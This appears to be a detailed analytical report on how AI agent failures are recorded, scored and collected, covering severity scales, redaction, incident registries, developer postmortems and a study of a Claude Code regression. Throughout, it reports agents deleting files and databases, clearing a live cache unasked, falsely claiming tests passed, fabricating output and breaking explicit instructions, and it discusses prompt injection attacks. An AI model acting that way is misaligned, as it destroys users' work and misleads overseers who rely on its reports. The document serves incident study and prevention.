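Models don't always take the same action twice, so "could not reproduce" means little without the number of runs. If a failure occurs in 10% of runs, there is about a 35% chance that it won't appear in ten runs (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). In the invented record, deletions occurred in six of ten runs on version 3.8.2 and none of ten on 3.8.1. If the two versions had the same failure rate, a difference this large would occur only about 1% of the time. A good reproduction note would also include what the agent did differently in the four harmless runs, such as using the folder's full path.

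The record should also include failed attempts. Listing them saves others from repeating them, and they may show that the failure depends on something the reporter hasn't noticed.

The reproduction rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users meet the failure, because the dummy project forces the time-out that triggers it. Calculating how often users meet it requires the number of sessions. One failure in 412 sessions is 0.24%, while one in the 38 sessions on version 3.8.2 is 2.6%. The rate for version 3.8.2 is more relevant if that version introduced the bug, but it rests on a single event, and its 95% confidence interval runs from under 0.1% to about 14%.

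This denominator should exclude sessions in which the agent deleted nothing. Otherwise, the agent would look safer the more time people spent asking it to explain code. Most reporters will know only their own team's figures, but these are still useful if the reporter states the unit and the period.

### Four parts of severity

In the worked record, the severity field keeps apart the harm done, the harm that was possible, whether anyone could undo it, and how sure the reporter is. The two harm scores use the same scale:

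| Score | Harm |
| :- | :- |
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Up to a day of one person's work |
| 2 | More than that, but only inside the reporter's own organisation |
| 3 | Loss to customers or other outsiders |
| 4 | Injury, or a loss that could close an organisation |

The record should limit what counts as possible harm, since one can imagine almost any shell command causing a catastrophe. A workable rule is to keep the agent's action and permissions as they were and suppose one realistic difference in the circumstances, such as a missing backup or a hook that failed to run. The reporter should name that difference.

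For comparison with the deleted results, a second invented event involves an agent with access to a live customer database. The agent issues a command to erase the database, and a hook blocks it. The company believes it has no backup.

| | Deleted results | Blocked database deletion |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Harm done | 2 | 0 |
| Harm possible | 2 | 4, if the hook had not run |
| Reversibility | Partial | None, had the command run |
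| Confidence | High | Medium: nobody has asked whether the hosting company keeps copies |
| Average of the two harm scores | 2 | 2 |

The two events have the same average score but call for different responses. The first team has to replace files and report a bug. The second has nothing to repair but should revoke the agent's access that day. Using only each event's higher score would rank the second event above the first and hide the fact that nobody lost anything in it. Counting only actual harm would give the second event a zero, and a vendor that sorts reports by severity might never read it.

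A record should have a separate field for confidence because early reports are often wrong about whether the damage can be reversed. If Lemkin had filed a record right after the Replit deletion, he might have entered "irreversible" based only on the agent's statement. The entry should therefore state its basis, in this case "agent's statement, not checked", so that readers know nobody has verified it.

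#### OWASP's AIVSS

The security organisation OWASP publishes AIVSS, a severity scale for agents. The current version appears to be 0.8, which Huang (2026) announced on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Spektion, a security company, still gave 0.8 as the version in mid-2026.

AIVSS starts from a score under CVSS, the standard system for rating security flaws from 0 to 10. It then adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

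uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features of the agent, including its autonomy, tools, memory and ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

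Suppose a minor flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 occurs in a capable agent whose factor sum is 6.5. With the default multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is (10 − 2.1) × (6.5 / 10) × 0.97 ≈ 5.0. This raises the score to 7.1, which OWASP classes as High. OWASP uses the same jump to argue for restricting the agent in such a case, since patching the flaw would barely lower the risk. That advice is useful, and the ten factors would also help a reporter estimate possible harm.

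AIVSS, though, is poorly suited to scoring the severity of incidents. It rates a weakness before its consequences are known, so the score doesn't reflect whether files were lost or a backup existed. Many agent failures also involve no attacker. To score the restarted shell, someone would have to invent a CVSS rating for an ordinary bug and then decide how far attackers had got in exploiting it.

Oddly, the mitigation factor also prevents even the worst flaw in the most powerful agent from being rated High if the assessor judges the protection to be strong. The sum in brackets can't exceed 10, so multiplying it by 0.67, the factor for strong protection, limits the score to 6.7, which is in the Medium band. OWASP describes the value of 0.67 as provisional.

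OWASP warns against reading much into the decimals. The scores are ordinal, meaning they rank findings without measuring the distance between them. OWASP advises users not to average them and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. The warning is sound, but it is somewhat inconsistent with a formula that adds and multiplies the scores.

### What to redact

Ezell and colleagues observe that voluntary incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning text. A public record can omit some of this material and still contain enough to diagnose the failure.

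| Material | Public replacement | What stays private |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Passwords and keys | A label such as `[database key 1]` | Nothing. The owner should cancel the key as well as removing it. |
| Personal data | A role, such as `[customer A]` | The original log, if an investigator may need it |
| Customers' code | A minimal reproduction with dummy files | The original code, with a hash in the record |
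| Working exploit text | A summary of how the attack works | The text itself, which goes to the vendor |

A redacted item should have the same label throughout the record. If an agent took a key from one file and used it on another system, the record should show `[database key 1]` in both places, because black bars would hide that it was the same key.

Careless redaction can also remove the cause of a failure from the record. If the writer of the invented record had replaced both folder names with `[path]`, readers could not have told that the tool ran the command in the wrong folder. If a long path contains the client's name, shortening it to `/project` hides the client and still shows how the folders are related.

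A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. If the reporter publishes the hash of a session log and later gives the log to an investigator, the investigator can compute the hash again and confirm that nobody has changed the file since. Readers can't learn what the log contains from its hash, so the record also needs a summary.

Hashes are a poor way to hide short or predictable values, and random labels are safer. There are only a million six-digit codes, and a computer can hash all of them almost instantly to see which one matches. The same attack works on email addresses if the attacker has a list of likely ones.

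A minimal reproduction is the smallest project that still produces the failure. For the deleted results, it needs two folders with the same name, some dummy files and a command that times out. It contains none of the customer's code and is more useful than a summary because the vendor can run it. The reporter has to check that the reduced project still fails. If it doesn't, something removed as irrelevant was part of the cause, and identifying it may explain the failure.

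Exploit text needs different treatment because publishing it would let anyone repeat the attack. The public record might explain that an email contained hidden instructions to forward a file and that the agent followed them. The vendor gets the exact wording, and the reporter can add it to the record once a fix has reached users.

Session identifiers are another way to point to evidence without revealing it. In a Hacker News thread with comments by bcherny, an Anthropic engineer, users posted the identifiers of sessions in which Claude Code had performed badly. The public can't learn anything about a session from its identifier, but the vendor may be able to use it to look up the session. One user wrote that they couldn't share theirs. Everyone else also has to rely on the vendor's reading of the log, so an identifier shouldn't be the only evidence in a record.

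### OpenTelemetry and the OECD framework

Two existing formats cover parts of such a record. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the names programs use for monitoring data, so that one company's tools can read another's data. A program that follows it records each operation, such as a model call or tool use, as a *span*.

Several fields in the worked record have direct equivalents in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The conventions have separate fields for the model that the program requested and the model that responded, as well as fields for the agent's version, the conversation's identifier, and the reason the model stopped generating text. The last of these would help diagnose an agent that stops early, because a model that reached its length limit has a different problem from one that ended its turn without reaching it.

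However, the most useful evidence is not recorded by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the system prompt, the messages, and the arguments and results of tool calls optional because they may be large or sensitive. A team that kept the default settings would know that its agent had used a shell tool but might not know which command it ran. The convention for tool calls also has no field for the folder in which the command ran, so even a team that recorded every optional field could miss the detail that explains the deleted results unless it added its own field.

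For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere with separate access controls and putting a reference to it in the span. An incident record could do the same, though the project has not yet documented a common format for those references.

The conventions are also still changing. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to the database company Greptime (2026). A search for the old name would miss newer data, so a record that borrows these fields should state which version it follows. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project had made no official release from there by 21 August.

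*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the OECD's framework for policymakers. It collects 88 possible criteria from four existing systems, including a public database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls, and keeps 29 of them. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

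| Field | OpenTelemetry | Perset and colleagues |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Time | Start and end of each operation | Date of first known occurrence, optional |
| Model and harness version | Yes, where available | One optional field for the system's name and version |
| Tool call and result | Optional, off by default | Only in the free-text description |
| Detecting hook | No | No |
| Harm and severity | No | Mandatory |
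| Reproduction | Some model settings, such as temperature and seed | Optional free text |
| Denominator | No field, but a team can count its conversations | No |
| Later corrections | No | No |

The two formats complement each other. OpenTelemetry records successful operations as well as failed ones, so it is a natural source for the denominator, but it has no field for harm. The OECD framework covers the harm and who suffered it, but includes little about how the agent came to cause it. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that people with privileged access may need further guidelines for reporting causes.

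The OECD's severity field is a single list: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. It separates possible harm from actual harm but doesn't record whether the harm is reversible or how confident the reporter is. The blocked database deletion would be a serious hazard and the lost results an incident, so the lost results would rank as more severe.

A record can also fill all seven mandatory fields and do little to help anyone find the cause. The poor record would meet the requirement if the annoyed user added a name, a screenshot, the type of harm and a tick beside "direct cause", and replaced "9/10" with "serious incident". The optional fields for the version and the steps to reproduce the incident would do more to help a vendor fix the shell. Perset and colleagues allow adopters of the framework to make more of its criteria mandatory, and a registry of agent failures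 could start with those two.

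## What existing public records contain and leave out

Several public collections record agent failures, but their entries usually lack the kind of detail that explained the deleted results in the worked record. Some are registries that editors compile from news stories, security advisories and company posts. Others are logs that a single developer publishes. Researchers have also begun to search for failures in coding sessions and bug reports that people put online for other reasons.

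### How an event enters the Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source for their registry, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. To find duplicates, they linked candidates that shared an identifier, a source or a quotation, or that had similar titles or the same vendor and date, and a curator reviewed every link. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a permanent identifier, such as AIR-2025-0061 for the Replit deletion.

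The team admitted an event only if they could fetch a page that supported it and copy out a sentence stating what happened. They set aside 52 leads that did not meet this requirement. Every record can therefore be traced to a source, but the source's claim may be wrong.

Wang and colleagues had language models check the 253 records in their own public catalogue against the most detailed sources the models could open, such as a company's account of what went wrong. Seventy-six records needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. A wrong model name can lead a vendor to test the wrong release. Two more records contradicted their sources. One of these repeated a headline that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, though the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error.

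### Why 38% is not a failure rate

Kumar and colleagues sort their records into four classes by how the event became public, and note separately whether it caused actual harm.

| Disclosure class | What it covers | Records | With realised harm |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| In the wild | An attack or attempted attack that somebody observed in real use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure | A failure that no attacker triggered | 92 | 87 (95%) |
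| Responsible disclosure | A flaw in a shipped product that somebody reported | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | A failure that researchers produced to show it was possible | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm. This share depends on how many records of each class the team happened to find, so it does not measure the chance that an agent failure hurts somebody or the risk of using an agent. If security researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations next year and nothing else changed, the share would fall to 27% without any agent having become safer.

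In the registry, the share of records that involve harm depends on which sources are counted. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 24% involve harm. One security research site, embracethered.com, supplied 75 of those records, none of which involve harm. Without that site the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%. Calculating a failure rate would also require a denominator, such as the total number of agent runs, and no registry has one.

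The same problem affects comparisons between levels of autonomy, and Kumar and colleagues rightly draw no conclusions about autonomy from them. Among those 336 records, 8% of those about simple assistants involve harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. But nearly all of the assistant records are disclosures and demonstrations, which hardly ever involve harm, while more than half of the records on fully autonomous systems are safety failures or events in the wild. Among safety failures alone, all 4 records about assistants involve harm, as do 13 of the 16 about fully autonomous systems.

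Of the 92 records of safety failures, the most relevant class here, only 38 describe a generative AI system that took the harmful action itself. Another 44 concern physical autonomous machines that use no generative AI, and in the remaining ten the system did not act on its own. A vendor who wants to test a coding agent against failures that need no attacker can therefore draw on at most 38 records.

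### What the registry's sources leave out

Many of the registry's fields are empty. The agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487 records. In 390 of them, the sources don't mention whether a safeguard held or failed. Kumar and colleagues leave the agent's authority, the size of any financial loss and whether anyone could reverse the damage out of their analysis because information on them is so sparse.

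These are gaps in the sources. A journalist who reports that an agent deleted a database has little reason to ask which folders the agent could write to, and may not get an answer. Kumar and colleagues mark such fields as unknown, and under their coding rules, a source's failure to mention a safeguard is not evidence that there wasn't one. This is the right way to handle missing data, but it leaves an investigator with little to work from. If someone had filed the hypothetical deletion from press reports, the record would probably include the vendor, the task and the lost files, but not the restarted shell that caused the deletion.

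The labels also lack an independent check. One curator made or settled all of the initial labels. A second person then checked all 487 records but could see those labels, and people tend to accept an answer they have already been shown, so Kumar and colleagues report no figure for agreement between coders. Wang and colleagues had two models from different vendors label their 253 incidents separately, and the models disagreed on at least one label in 134 of them. That figure doesn't apply directly to the registry because the labeling scheme was different, but it suggests that independent coding of the registry would have produced many disagreements. Kumar and colleagues flag 113 records in which it is debatable who or what acted.

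They also disclose a commercial interest. Their employer sells security products for agents, so it benefits if agents look dangerous and existing tests look inadequate. When they froze the data, a corrections process independent of the employer was planned but not yet in place. The links and quotations partly make up for this, since a sceptical reader can check any record against its source.

### Checking a benchmark against the registry

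Kumar and colleagues see the registry mainly as a way to find the kinds of failure a test suite misses, and they try this on InjecAgent, a prompt injection benchmark. In each case, a user makes an ordinary request and a tool's output contains an attacker's instruction. Combining 17 user tools with 62 attacks gives 1,054 cases.

The registry divides agents into 12 "surfaces", such as coding agents, browser agents and memory stores. Kumar and colleagues matched each of InjecAgent's user tools to the surface where people would most likely use it. Enterprise assistants and browser agents got 434 cases each, coding agents got 186, and the other nine surfaces got none. All 1,054 cases involve an attacker, so they don't test for failures that happen without one, such as an agent wiping a live database during a code freeze.

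InjecAgent was designed to test only prompt injection, so it would be unfair to call this a fault. The figure of three surfaces out of 12 also depends on the matching, since all the cases run in one generic harness, which the registry would class under a fourth surface, agent frameworks. The audit is more useful as a warning to vendors whose safety tests consist mostly of suites like this one. To cover failures that occur without an attacker, they would have to vary the workload, the state of the files, the agent's permissions and the means of recovery.

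In the catalogue of Wang and colleagues, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on shipped products were prompt injections. Only 2 of the 72 incidents that had caused harm in real use were prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker. Security researchers therefore mostly demonstrate a different kind of failure from the one that causes most of the reported harm. Wang and colleagues also rebuilt incidents and ran five current models on them. Every model caused harm more often in the rebuilds without an attacker than in the prompt injections.

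### Three broader collections

The AI Incident Database, which the OECD's framework drew on, covers all kinds of AI and groups public reports of the same event into one incident. Editors can add optional labels for the harm, the system's autonomy and the possible causes. The OECD's monitor groups news stories and includes hazards as well as incidents, with labels for severity, location and the people affected. According to Kumar and colleagues' comparison, neither consistently requires an entry to specify which tools an agent had, what triggered the failure or whether a safeguard worked. Their own registry fills that gap, which gave them a reason to look for it, but the OECD's mandatory fields support their finding.

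A newer collection, the Orca AI Incident Archive, concentrates on agents. FlashLabs released it on 24 September 2026 as part of OrcaRouter, a product that passes requests on to AI models, according to Mynavi News (2026). It then held 354 entries, and anyone may download and reuse the data. Harm was confirmed in 127 entries, or 36%. This figure isn't comparable with Kumar and colleagues' 38%, because 70 of the entries are policy news, which the other registry doesn't collect. The archive classifies its entries mostly by type of attack. The largest attack category is the theft of credentials to use someone else's AI account, with 55 entries, while runaway agents account for 25.

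### Wu's 22 postmortems

Somebody who runs an agent and keeps its logs can supply details that the registries leave out. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is the most detailed public example. It describes failures in a personal assistant that Wu built on OpenClaw. The assistant has run on one Mac since March 2026. It exchanges messages with its user over WhatsApp and Discord, keeps about 1,100 notes, and runs around 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest.

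Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu wrote full postmortems (accounts of how a failure came about) for 22 incidents. All were silent failures, in which something went wrong in the live system while every automatic check showed no problem. Each postmortem had to include a timeline and distinguish what triggered the failure, what spread it and what hid it.

| Class of silent failure | Incidents | Example |
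| :- | :- | :- |
| Quirks of the environment | 1 | macOS lacks a standard command that a protective script needed, so the script reported every tool as unavailable |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, and the live system kept it in a fourth |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A provider's free quota ran out, but the alert gave only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
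| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into an industry analysis |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A developer finished and tested a new job, but nobody scheduled it |

The fabricated analysis shows how much a good postmortem can explain. Every night a model extracts points of interest from about 290 notes, and a second model call looks for themes in those points. One night a malformed character in a scraped web page cut a request short, and the server returned an error. A logging function wrote the error to the same output channel as the extracted points, so the job saved lines like "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if they had come from the notes. When asked to find themes in a list of these errors, the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models). The assistant sent it to the user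 as a routine digest. The most important fix was sending diagnostic messages to a separate channel, which took one redirection operator.

Without the intermediate files, an outsider would probably have blamed the model for hallucinating. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible" because the system turns an error into text that reads like normal output. Four incidents are of this kind, though in one the plausible text came from a simple fallback script after the model call had failed.

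#### Who noticed

Wu estimates that a person reading the assistant's output caught about 70% of the silent failures. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none, but this is expected because an error caught by a test would never have become a silent incident. The 70% may be high because Wu reads the output unusually closely, setting aside half an hour a week for it.

The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. The one hidden longest was a failed backup to an external disk, caused by macOS denying the scheduled job access. Wu tested and rejected six other explanations before finding this cause. The search took weeks partly because macOS was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the system recorded that as normal. Elastic's empty hook logs were ambiguous in the same way.

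Wu therefore proposes a sensible addition to Ezell and colleagues' list, which is that incident reports should include how long a failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. The worked record can show both, since it gives the times of first action and detection and names the detecting hook, but it would need another field for a failure that a person noticed.

#### What the defences did

By June the system had 827 automatic checks, many of which Wu had added after earlier failures. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place at the time could not have fully caught any of them beforehand, though they gave some warning in two cases. In 12 cases, the problem was of a kind that nobody had thought to check for. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would go at least halfway towards blocking a repeat of 13 of the incidents.

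That suggests recording failures may help prevent repeats, but the evidence is thin. The 13 out of 15 is the operator's own assessment, and eight weeks is a short time to see whether failures recur. One comparison in the study is more persuasive. After Wu fixed a missing line of code in one script, an automated tool made the same mistake in eight others two days later. Where Wu had turned a lesson into a scan of the whole codebase, no failure of that type had recurred by 11 June.

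Checks can also be useless without anyone knowing. For months, 67 checks passed every time without executing any code. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking something and seeing that a new check did not report it. Developers who install a detecting hook could test it the same way, since a hook that has never fired on a deliberate failure may not be working.

Wu's study is limited to one system. Claude helped build that system, and Wu and Claude together classified the incidents and wrote the postmortems and the paper. No one independently checked the labels, though others can examine the postmortems and the code, which are public. A larger limitation for a vendor is that much of the detail concerns scripts and settings on one Mac.

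Some of what public records leave out would help other users of the same software. In one incident, the agent saved notes in a file it had named `HEARTBEAT.md`. The runtime treats any file with that name as a control file, and the notes made the model reply with a short acknowledgement code. Another program strips that code from outgoing messages, so the user got no answers for 13 hours. Anyone whose agent can write to that folder could run into the same fault, and with a public record they would not have to investigate it themselves.

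### Crosley's hooks

*Every Hook Is a Scar* (Crosley, 2026) describes a less formal log. Crosley, a developer who runs Claude Code unsupervised for long stretches, has written 84 hooks for it and claims that each exists because something went wrong in production.

Crosley's claim about his hooks is overstated, because his own table assigns only 37 of the 84 to a type of failure, such as exposed credentials (12) or destructive operations (8). The other 47 enforce the conventions of particular projects, track costs or are experiments. *Anatomy of a Claw* explains that the first hook stopped the model from suggesting OpenAI's products. *Claude Code Hooks* gives a different total of 95 hooks.

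The accounts of individual hooks are more informative than the total. On 21 March 2026, Crosley asked an agent to find out why pages on one of his websites were loading slowly. The agent identified out-of-date cached copies as a possible cause and cleared the live site's entire cache. One page's load time rose from under a second to more than 14 seconds. The agent had used valid credentials and a tool it was allowed to use, and clearing a cache is a normal debugging step. That night Crosley wrote two hooks, short scripts that block such commands unless a human types a passphrase. No agent has tried to clear the cache since, so nobody knows how well the hooks work.

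Another hook is for agents that claim to have run tests without running them. In one session the agent reported that all tests passed, but Crosley found no test command in the session log. He counted seven such reports in 60 sessions, or 12%, and then wrote the hook, which looks for phrases like "should pass" in the agent's closing message and requires evidence. He says the figure then fell to under 2%. Some of that fall may be real, but Crosley concedes that a model could avoid the hook by phrasing the same claim more confidently.

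*What Actually Breaks When You Run AI Agents Unsupervised* (Crosley, 2026) sorts the failures from more than 500 sessions into seven types, which Crosley says cover 94% of them. He puts false test reports at 12% of all failures needing human help, not of all sessions. The shares in his table add up to 100%, so they are presumably shares of that 94%. He did all the sorting himself, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. The post includes code for several hooks, which other developers can copy to see whether they catch anything.

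### Mining coding sessions

Registries and private logs both depend on somebody deciding that a failure is worth writing up. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by studying the sessions directly. Some developers use tools that save their conversations with coding agents to public code repositories. The paper uses 20,574 sessions from two collections of these logs, covering 1,639 repositories and dating from September 2024 to April 2026.

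An episode counted as a failure only if the developer visibly objected to or corrected the agent. GPT-5.4 processed each session and proposed 29,896 episodes. Many were false alarms, because the model often flagged behaviour as poor when the developer had not complained, or attributed problems to the agent without evidence in the log. A second pass with the same model removed nearly half, leaving 16,118. Two experts examined 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine failures.

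| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
| :- | :- |
| Agent violated an explicit constraint | 38% |
| Agent misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Agent misreported its own work | 23% |
| Agent wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Agent misdiagnosed the project or its state | 12% |
| Agent went beyond the request | 10% |
| Agent issued a malformed command or tool call | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of harm that agents cause in ordinary use, describes an example of the most common problem. A developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service by adding new code without changing existing code. The agent changed existing code anyway, and the developer spent several hours debugging.

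In about 90% of the 16,118 episodes in Tang and colleagues' data, the developer lost only time or trust, and just 11 episodes caused hard-to-reverse damage to a system. Among episodes whose ending is in the log, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91% of cases and corrected itself in only 3%. The 3% excludes mistakes that the agent fixed before the developer objected, because an episode was counted only if it contained an objection.

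Even with the whole conversation, the cause was often unclear. Tang and colleagues' model labelled it "cannot determine" in 27% of all episodes, and in about half of those involving faulty code or false reports. Two human annotators agreed on the cause only 65% of the time. The researchers suggest saving snapshots of the project alongside the conversation, which would provide much the same evidence as the disk checks in the worked record.

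The most common identified cause was failure to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received, at 36%, while lost context accounted for 4%. Some of those instruction failures may have been cases of lost context, because a conversation log may not show whether the harness had since dropped the instruction.

### Mining bug reports

People also report agent failures in public issue trackers, but these reports are mixed with many ordinary defects, so a vendor can't simply treat its tracker as a log of agent failures. Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, read more than 3,800 bug reports on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The most frequent complaints were API errors (18%), terminal problems (14%) and commands that failed (13%).

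*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) has a narrower scope, covering only reports of agents mishandling files. It identifies 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came mainly from social media, forums and blogs. There was confirmed harm in 158 of the reports. The others described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

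The damage in these reports is much worse than in the session logs. Among the reports of harm or attacks that mention recovery, 40% describe a loss that was wholly or partly permanent, and another 29% describe a loss that took substantial effort to repair. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads an unquoted `~` as shorthand for that directory. In the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent continued as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and made false statements, such as inventing test results, in 11%.

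Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes, and found that the harness contributed to 218 of the 290 reports and the model to 168, with many reports in both groups. The researchers, who have built a file system meant to replace harness safeguards, count it against the harness when a safeguard fails to stop a model's error, so these totals don't show that harnesses make more mistakes than models. Their breakdown of broken instructions is more useful to an investigator. In 38 reports the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 the harness had dropped it from the context, with at least ten reports given both labels. Investigating the case of the `output` folders required telling these two explanations apart, and both evidently occur in practice.

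### Why the collections disagree

Someone who wanted to know how often agents disobey their users would get a different answer from each collection.

| | Wang and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Source | Publicly reported incidents | Mostly GitHub issues | Coding sessions |
| Agent broke an instruction | 8 of 199 (4%) | 56 of 290 (19%) | 38% of 16,118 episodes |
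| Agent followed an attacker's text | 82 of 199 (41%) | 21 of 290 (7%) | No such category |
| Damage hard or impossible to undo | No such category | 69% of those that mention recovery | 11 of 16,118 (0.07%) |

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Wang and colleagues give each incident a single root cause, so an agent that deleted the wrong database despite an order is listed only under "wrong target". Tang and colleagues allow several labels. Most of the rest comes from which failures people choose to report. A developer whose home directory has disappeared opens an issue or posts about it, but one whose agent built infinite scrolling instead of numbered pages corrects the agent and continues working, so only a session log records the mistake. Session logs can also be lost. One of the tools that Tang and colleagues relied on saves its logs inside the project folder, so an agent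 that deleted the folder could delete the logs too.

Any one collection is of limited use to a vendor. From a registry, a vendor can learn that agents have failed in nine kinds of product that its tests don't cover, but seldom why they failed. Wu can trace a failure to one malformed character but can't say whether anyone else has had the same failure.

Tang and colleagues come closest to a rate, because they know how many sessions they searched. They found 0.13 episodes per developer message in code editors and 0.05 in terminals. Those figures hold for developers who publish their sessions, but probably not for companies that keep theirs private. The overall rate fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but that may not mean releases improved, because developers also moved towards terminals, where the rate is lower. The larger of the two collections doesn't record which model was running,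 so nobody can match the fall to particular releases.

Laboratory tests can supply what public records leave out, but only for tasks that researchers have chosen. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,794 runs by seven models in three harnesses, with the model, harness and task known for every run. Failures tended to start early and stay hidden until the agent could no longer recover. Such a study can compare two models fairly, but a vendor cannot use it to estimate how often either one fails for its customers, because the 89 tasks are not a sample of what customers ask for. Only the vendor has records of sessions from across its user base, and it would still have to find the failures in them.

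## A test case: the Claude Code regression of spring 2026

Outsiders can compare a developer's logs of the Claude Code regression of spring 2026 with the vendor's account of its own mistakes, because the two cover some of the same weeks. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, the AMD director whose hook counts came up earlier, filed issue #42796 in Anthropic's public tracker for Claude Code. In the title, she called the tool unusable for complex engineering since "the Feb updates". Three weeks later, Anthropic published a postmortem in which it blamed three of its own changes. The postmortem does not fully confirm the issue, because the sharpest deterioration in the logs came before the first of those changes.

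vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026) dates the filing to 2 April and counts more than 2,200 reactions within days. Claw Times puts it on a Friday, which would be 3 April. A difference in time zones could explain that.

### Whose logs they were

Laurenzo filed the issue, but Ben Vanik analysed the data, according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026). *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted by the GitHub user benvanik (2026), contains the full analysis and the hook's code. The analysis covers 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks (stretches of reasoning text) from 30 January to 1 April. Press accounts of the issue give the same figures.

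TechRadar described this as the company's analysis, but the files appear to come from one developer. Laurenzo wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, but the analysis contains no separate data from them. Vanik also worked in an unusual way, running agents on compilers and GPU drivers for half an hour or more at a time, sometimes dozens at once, with over 5,000 words of standing instructions. A fault that appears in such sessions might never affect someone who asks only for a small fix.

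### Reads and edits

Vanik divides the logs into a good period, a transition and a degraded period.

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interrupts per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

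The most quoted figure comes from the first row. It is all reads divided by all edits, regardless of order, though Claw Times describes it as the number of reads before an edit. Reads fell from 46.5% of tool calls to 31.0%, while edits rose from 7.1% to 15.4%, so most of the drop in the ratio comes from the rise in edits. In March the agent still read files twice as often as it edited them. A developer who moved from investigating old code to writing new code could produce the same shift with an unchanged agent.

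The second row is better evidence because it depends on what the agent did before each edit. The share of edits made without a recent read of the file rose from one in 16 to one in three, which is a large increase. Vanik overstates the change when he writes that the model always read the file first in the good period, since his own table has 72 edits from those two weeks without a recent read.

Subagents, which the main agent starts to do part of its work, could account for some of it. They made 26% of Vanik's requests in March, and one of their jobs was research. If a subagent read a file and the main agent then edited it, the main agent might appear to have edited the file without reading it first. Vanik doesn't explain how he counted such cases.

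### 173 hits against none

Vanik's hook ran each time Claude tried to end its turn. It searched the closing message for phrases such as "good stopping point", and on the first match it blocked the stop and sent the model a rebuke. To avoid an endless loop, it let the model's next attempt through unchecked.

Vanik reports 173 hits in the 17 days after 8 March and none before. The daily counts cover only his work on IREE, a compiler project, yet they add up to 176. The five categories don't match the total either. The hits averaged ten a day but were very unevenly spread. The hook caught nothing from 9 to 13 March, and more than half of its hits fell on three days.

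The earlier count of zero is harder to accept than the count of 173. Vanik doesn't say when he installed the hook, but he writes that he added every phrase after a specific incident and that nobody needed the hook in the good period. If so, he probably installed it around the time of its first hits, and the earlier count is zero only because the hook wasn't running yet. The list of phrases also seems to have grown. The published script has 49 patterns, but Vanik mentions "30+" in the text, and one of his example phrases there, "natural checkpoint", matches none of the patterns.

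His own figures show that the behaviour wasn't new. In a separate count of user prompts, he found six before 8 March in which users corrected the agent for dodging ownership of a problem, and 13 after. That rise, over a shorter period, suggests that the agent got worse, but by much less than the rise from zero to 173 suggests.

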